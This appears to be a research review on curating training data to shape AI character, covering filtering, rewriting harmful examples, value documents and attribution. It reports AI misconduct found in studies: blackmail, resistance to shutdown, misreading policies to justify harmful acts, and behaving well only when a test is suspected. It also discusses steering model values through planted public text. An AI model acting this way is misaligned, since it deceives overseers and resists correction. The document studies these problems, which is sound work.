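Developers who describe removing text from pretraining data mostly report doing so for reasons other than character. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models from scratch. Accuracy on a test of dangerous knowledge fell by 33% relative to random guessing. Beam's developers removed duplicates, sexual content and personal data from its pretraining text, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). They taught the model principles only after pretraining, by training a separate copy on safety data and distilling that copy into the final model.

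Removing documents has worked less well for character. In Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs, removing text about AI helped less than adding documents about well-behaved AIs. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, an Alignment Forum post by Rosser and Lee, reports that filtering fine-tuning data reliably reduced only one of seven habits, refusing harmful requests.

The fine-tuning result may not carry over to pretraining. Rosser and Lee's model probably had most of these habits before fine-tuning, whereas filtering documents before pretraining might stop a habit from forming. But a pretraining corpus is far larger and more varied, so a filter is more likely to leave in other documents that teach the same habit.

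### Correcting instead of deleting

Rewriting influential examples worked better than deleting them in Luo and colleagues' experiments. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) makes the same comparison for emergent misalignment. Epifano fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice and an equal number of harmless conversations. Before training, Epifano either deleted a random part of the bad advice or had another model rewrite that part as correct advice. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

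| Share of the bad advice changed | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The difference at 10% could be due to chance because there were only three runs per condition, but the other differences are clearer. Correction also improved the models' medical answers. The same ordering appeared in a Gemma model and with bad financial advice.

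Part of the gap between deletion and correction comes from the experiment's design. Every run had the same number of training steps, so runs with fewer examples repeated each one more often. The model trained on bad answers about 4,600 times when half the bad advice was deleted, compared with about 3,400 times when the same half was corrected. Epifano also tried replacing a quarter of the bad advice with an equal number of correct answers to new medical questions, which removes this imbalance. Misalignment was then 23.1%, halfway between the results for deletion and correction. More good data therefore explains some of the benefit, but it remains uncertain how much depends on correcting the particular wrong examples.

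Correction may work for ordinary traits too. Epifano describes work by Engels and Nanda in which dropping the prompts linked to three traits of a Gemini model had almost no effect, but replacing the answers with another model's removed two of the traits.

#### Rewriting web pages

Most pretraining documents are not answers to a question, so they need a different kind of correction. Maini and colleagues scored web pages for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite harmful ones to keep the information and explain what was wrong. This produced about 100 billion tokens. They also turned the most harmful pages into moral lessons and conversations in which someone declines a harmful request.

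These changes, together with filtering and tags marking unsafe text, cut the success rate of attempts to extract harmful replies from 38.8% to 8.4% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The model also refused harmless requests somewhat more often. According to Epifano's summary of the study, rewriting unsafe text lowered the success rate more than filtering it out did.

In one example, the original page is an archive entry for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The entry notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rewritten version opens with a child asking a parent about the picture, and the parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of history connected with racism. This exchange adds a moral judgement that the archive entry lacked, but it omits the place, the year and the trade in souvenirs, so a rewrite can lose facts even when it is meant to preserve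 them.

### Adding documents about a value

In an April 2026 study, Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested whether documents teach a value better than examples do. They trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model on roughly 2,500 synthetic documents about animal welfare, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then trained both copies on ordinary conversations unrelated to animals. They tested the models with 26 questions, and a language model judged each reply on points such as whether it offered a less harmful alternative.

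| Unrelated conversations in later training | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a large advantage at first, but the comparison was uneven. The model given documents was trained on 5.12 million tokens of relevant text, about 27 times as many as the other model's 0.19 million. By the end of the later training, the difference between the two models was no longer significant.

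The paper's list of contributions describes the gains as surviving later fine-tuning, which is too strong, because the first model lost about a third of its score and all of its advantage over the second. But the table doesn't show that the first model's compassion disappeared, because the second model's score rose. Ordinary conversations may have made both models better at this kind of question. In another experiment, general instruction data alone raised a base model's score from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%.

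The documents presented concern for animal welfare as something that successful institutions practise because it leads to better results, and never told the model to care about animals. A model could learn this as a fact and recommend humane methods because they are efficient. Documents that also described AI assistants as naturally compassionate worked better than documents about welfare alone, as persona selection would predict. The training also made the model more compassionate towards people, whom the documents never mentioned, than training on documents about urban density did. That gain survived later fine-tuning and suggests that the model learned something broader than facts about animals, although a general belief that kindness leads to better results would produce the same effect.

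Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Midtraining*, tried a larger version with a 120-billion-parameter model and 394 million tokens of documents based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The models trained on these documents had a blackmail rate 18.5 percentage points lower than a model that received only ordinary text in midtraining. The gap was still 17.5 points after fine-tuning on conversations and then on school mathematics.

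Other gains faded after the first round of fine-tuning. The documents no longer helped when a user pushed back over two turns, when two values conflicted, or when the test compared behaviour with and without monitoring. Changing the order of the documents or adding written reasoning to them made little lasting difference. Cho and colleagues suspect that the effect comes mainly from making the subject more prominent. Neither they nor Anthropic had a control group trained on documents about badly behaved AIs, which could have tested this.

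### What developers report about training for character

Anthropic reports that it has used documents about Claude's intended character, along with its other new training methods, to train every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. *Claude's new constitution* adds that Claude uses the constitution to write many kinds of training data, including conversations where the constitution might be relevant and material that helps Claude understand it. In one set of about 12,000 stories, AI characters show what Anthropic calls good "mental health", for example by setting boundaries and staying calm in hard conversations. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

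Anthropic also compared training on documents with training on conversations that gave the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions, which Anthropic considers a test of behaviour. It thinks models are used to learning facts from documents, and that conversations mostly teach them how to use those facts.

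In 2026, a Google DeepMind team trained Gemini 3 Flash on invented forum threads, emails and research papers about a Gemini with certain good traits, followed by conversations that demonstrated those traits. The conversations improved behaviour on all four safety tests, and the documents improved it on most. But the team spent weeks without positive results from the documents, and the model often lost other abilities. The team had more success when it started from a pretrained model instead of a finished assistant.

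Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* traces most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour to pretraining and fine-tuning on example replies together, not to reinforcement learning. This supports paying attention to the two earlier stages but does not separate their effects. Li and colleagues found the two kinds of training complementary. In one Qwen model, training on documents explaining a model's intended behaviour, then on example conversations, cut misconduct in agent tests from 68% to 5%, far more than either did alone.

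### Taking a position or describing a scene

How a document is written may matter as much as its subject. In *Assert, don't describe* (June 2026), Brazilek and Dunn tested ten features of writing about animals. For each feature, they wrote 100 pairs of short passages on the same topics, one with the feature and one without. They fine-tuned separate copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the passages with the feature and on those without it, using five random seeds, and repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

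The test offered 50 pairs of answers that used nearly the same words about animals but reached different conclusions. If the pro-animal answer has n tokens and the other has m, the model's preference is

S = (1/n) log p(pro-animal answer) − (1/m) log p(other answer).

The table gives S after training on passages with the feature, minus S after training on passages without it.

| Feature of the passages | Llama, 1 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
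|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluative claims | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Narrative | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Events happening now | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| First person | +0.003 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
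| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position from text that asserts it, but learns only the scene from text that describes a scene. They therefore advise writers to assert the position. The results for moral vocabulary support this fairly well, because passages that mentioned duty and cruelty raised the preference above its starting value in both models.

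Certainty fits the conclusion less well. In the example Brazilek and Dunn print, sensors have confirmed an animal in a ventilation shaft in the confident passage, and suggest one in the other. Neither passage expresses a moral position. Brazilek and Dunn acknowledge that the pro-animal answers in their test are somewhat more declarative, and the other answers more concessive. Training on confident sentences could favour the pro-animal answers because of their grammar.

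Both models also preferred the pro-animal answer in 48 of the 50 cases before any training. Llama's preference fell from 0.774 to 0.688 after training on the confident passages, and to 0.496 after training on the uncertain ones. The confident passages preserved more of this existing preference but did not create it.

#### Why attribution favoured dated facts

The study of Wikipedia edits about animal welfare seemed to find the reverse. The edits that consistently had the highest attribution scores shared "concrete, dated detail", according to *Advocates can influence LLM values by editing Wikipedia*, a summary of the study. Brief political positions did not consistently rank near the top.

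The contrast arises partly because the two studies use "concrete" differently. For Brazilek and Dunn, it means sensory detail, such as the feel of cold steel or the sound of claws on a duct. In the Wikipedia study, it means a company's commitment and the year the company made it. Neither study tested the other's kind of detail. A difference in models cannot explain the contrast, since the Wikipedia ranking and the main framing experiment both used the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

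The measures also differ. The Wikipedia scores were mostly for questions about company policies, where a dated commitment is useful. Brazilek and Dunn first tried a similar measure on their own passages. On that measure, only moral vocabulary and hedging had strong effects, and these almost vanished when both passages in a pair used the same words about animals. Nine features, however, affected the model's preference between answers.

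This is some evidence for two kinds of learning, because wording that hardly affected predictions about a topic did affect which conclusion the model favoured. It is weak evidence about dispositions, since the preference is also a text prediction and the models were never asked for advice. An experiment could settle the matter by training models on four versions of a report about a supermarket's promise on eggs, with or without the date and with or without a judgement. If the date improved answers about the promise and the judgement changed the advice a model gives to a caterer, that would show two kinds of learning.

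#### Reasons and repeated patterns

Documents can convey a value by explaining it or by giving specific rules, as well as by asserting it. Li and colleagues compared documents that stated five rules alone with documents that also explained the reasons for them, and with documents that split them into many more specific rules. Both changes reduced misconduct. With the five rules alone, one model misread its own policies to justify harmful actions 20% of the time. The more specific rules reduced this to 12%, and the explanations reduced it to 2%.

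A set of documents can also teach something that no single document does. Google DeepMind's team wrote example conversations in which the model sensibly asked for clarification, and the trained model then asked for clarification even when asked "What is 1+1?" The team now has a language model look for patterns across batches of its training data. In its documents about Gemini, it found too many scenes in which a character criticises Gemini and then realises that Gemini was right. The same could happen with stories like Marlin's. If every AI in the corpus that faces a difficult choice ends up switched off, a model might learn to stop work whenever a task gets difficult.

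### What attribution can add

Attribution is most useful here for suggesting documents to inspect. A developer worried about resistance to shutdown already knows to search for stories about rogue machines, but influence scores can also turn up documents the developer wouldn't think to search for. For example, a story about a man dying of thirst ranked high in influence on an assistant's refusal to be shut down.

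Scoring a whole pretraining corpus with gradients takes about as much arithmetic as training on it once, or roughly 6ND operations for a model with N parameters and a corpus of D tokens. For a dense model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that is 9 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 6 million hours on an H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed. An index like TrackStar's would grow from 87 terabytes to about 8 petabytes. A 1-billion-parameter classifier could score the same corpus with about 1/300 of the computation, since it needs no gradients and has far fewer parameters.

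The two could work together:

1. Score a random sample of a few million documents for a behaviour, with separate scores for a related knowledge question.
2. Read the documents at both ends of the behaviour ranking, and describe what they have in common.
3. Train a small classifier to find such documents in the whole corpus.
4. Rewrite or remove some of them in a smaller training run, and do the same with random documents as a control.
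5. Change the full corpus only if the behaviour changes more than it does in the control.

The retraining steps are essential because a developer choosing data for a new model can compute scores only on an older model, and scores transfer poorly from one model to another.

At the scale of fine-tuning, judging examples by reading them may work better than attribution. Epifano spent about 12 hours of H100 time computing attribution scores for 13,698 examples and needed 20 more training runs to check the ranking. Having a language model judge the examples' content cost a few dollars. Correcting the 685 examples it rated most harmful reduced misalignment to 22.3%, while correcting the 685 with the highest attribution scores reduced it to 25.1%. The second set included 159 harmless examples. Epifano notes that attribution estimates the effect of deleting an example, but a developer who plans to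 rewrite the example needs to know the effect of rewriting it.

Attribution helps even less with wording. Brazilek and Dunn tried MAGIC on their matched passages before turning to the preference test. As they increased the number of pairs from 100 to 1,000, the estimated effects shrank towards zero, and those that had looked largest changed sign. Passages that differ in a single feature have almost the same gradients, so the difference between them is smaller than the noise.

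### Objections to curating for character

#### Losing knowledge of harm

A model trained without text about cruelty or fraud may fail to recognise either. This is partly why Maini and colleagues rewrite harmful pages instead of deleting them. Removing text about AI would also harm safety work, because a model trained without text on how AI systems can deceive their developers would be poor at monitoring other models and at advising a government writing rules for them.

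Adding documents about good conduct avoids this problem because the model keeps what it knows about bad conduct. That knowledge may even be useful. OpenAI found that a model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs gave chat replies at least as good as those of a model trained without them. Deletion is easier to defend for detailed weapons knowledge, because few users need it and O'Brien and colleagues found that it is hard to restore by later training.

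#### Knowing the approved answer

A model may learn which answer its developer wants without becoming any more likely to act on it. Google DeepMind's first models trained on documents could list the intended traits when asked for important principles, but did not reliably show them in conversation. In the charter experiment by Baines and colleagues, the model endorsed rules it had mostly stopped following. OpenAI raises the possibility that documents about AI safety make a model better at recognising tests, so that it behaves well when it suspects one.

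This is more a reason to test models over several turns than to avoid the documents. Some failures, such as giving up a correct opinion when the user objects, cannot appear in a single reply. Google DeepMind's team had another model spend five turns trying to make the trained model violate a trait, changing its approach as it went. Cho and colleagues' results also support multi-turn tests, since the benefits that faded included resistance to pressure over just two turns.

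#### Who chooses the values

Brazilek and Tidmarsh chose to instil compassion for animals, which their organisation promotes. They acknowledge that the same method could instil undesirable values, and they call for audits of pretraining data, disclosure of such interventions and a process in which many groups help choose the values. A corpus without such interventions would still not be neutral. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every dataset they examined, although no one appears to have chosen that balance.

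Outsiders can also try to influence a model through public text. In the discussion of the Wikipedia study, one reader objected that planned editing conflicts with Wikipedia's neutrality, and another warned about Wikipedia's rule against recruiting people to sway disputes. Defenders replied that the edits were factual, well sourced and made the articles more balanced. Brazilek and Dunn's advice to take a position would be harder to defend that way, so advocates who follow it would have to publish elsewhere.

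Anthropic argues that publishing Claude's constitution lets people tell intended from unintended behaviour. That helps outsiders judge the goal, but they would also need to know what a developer added to the training data, how much, and what it removed. Maini and colleagues propose that every dataset come with a report card listing how much harmful text of each kind it contains. A similar card could list the documents a developer wrote or rewrote to teach a value.
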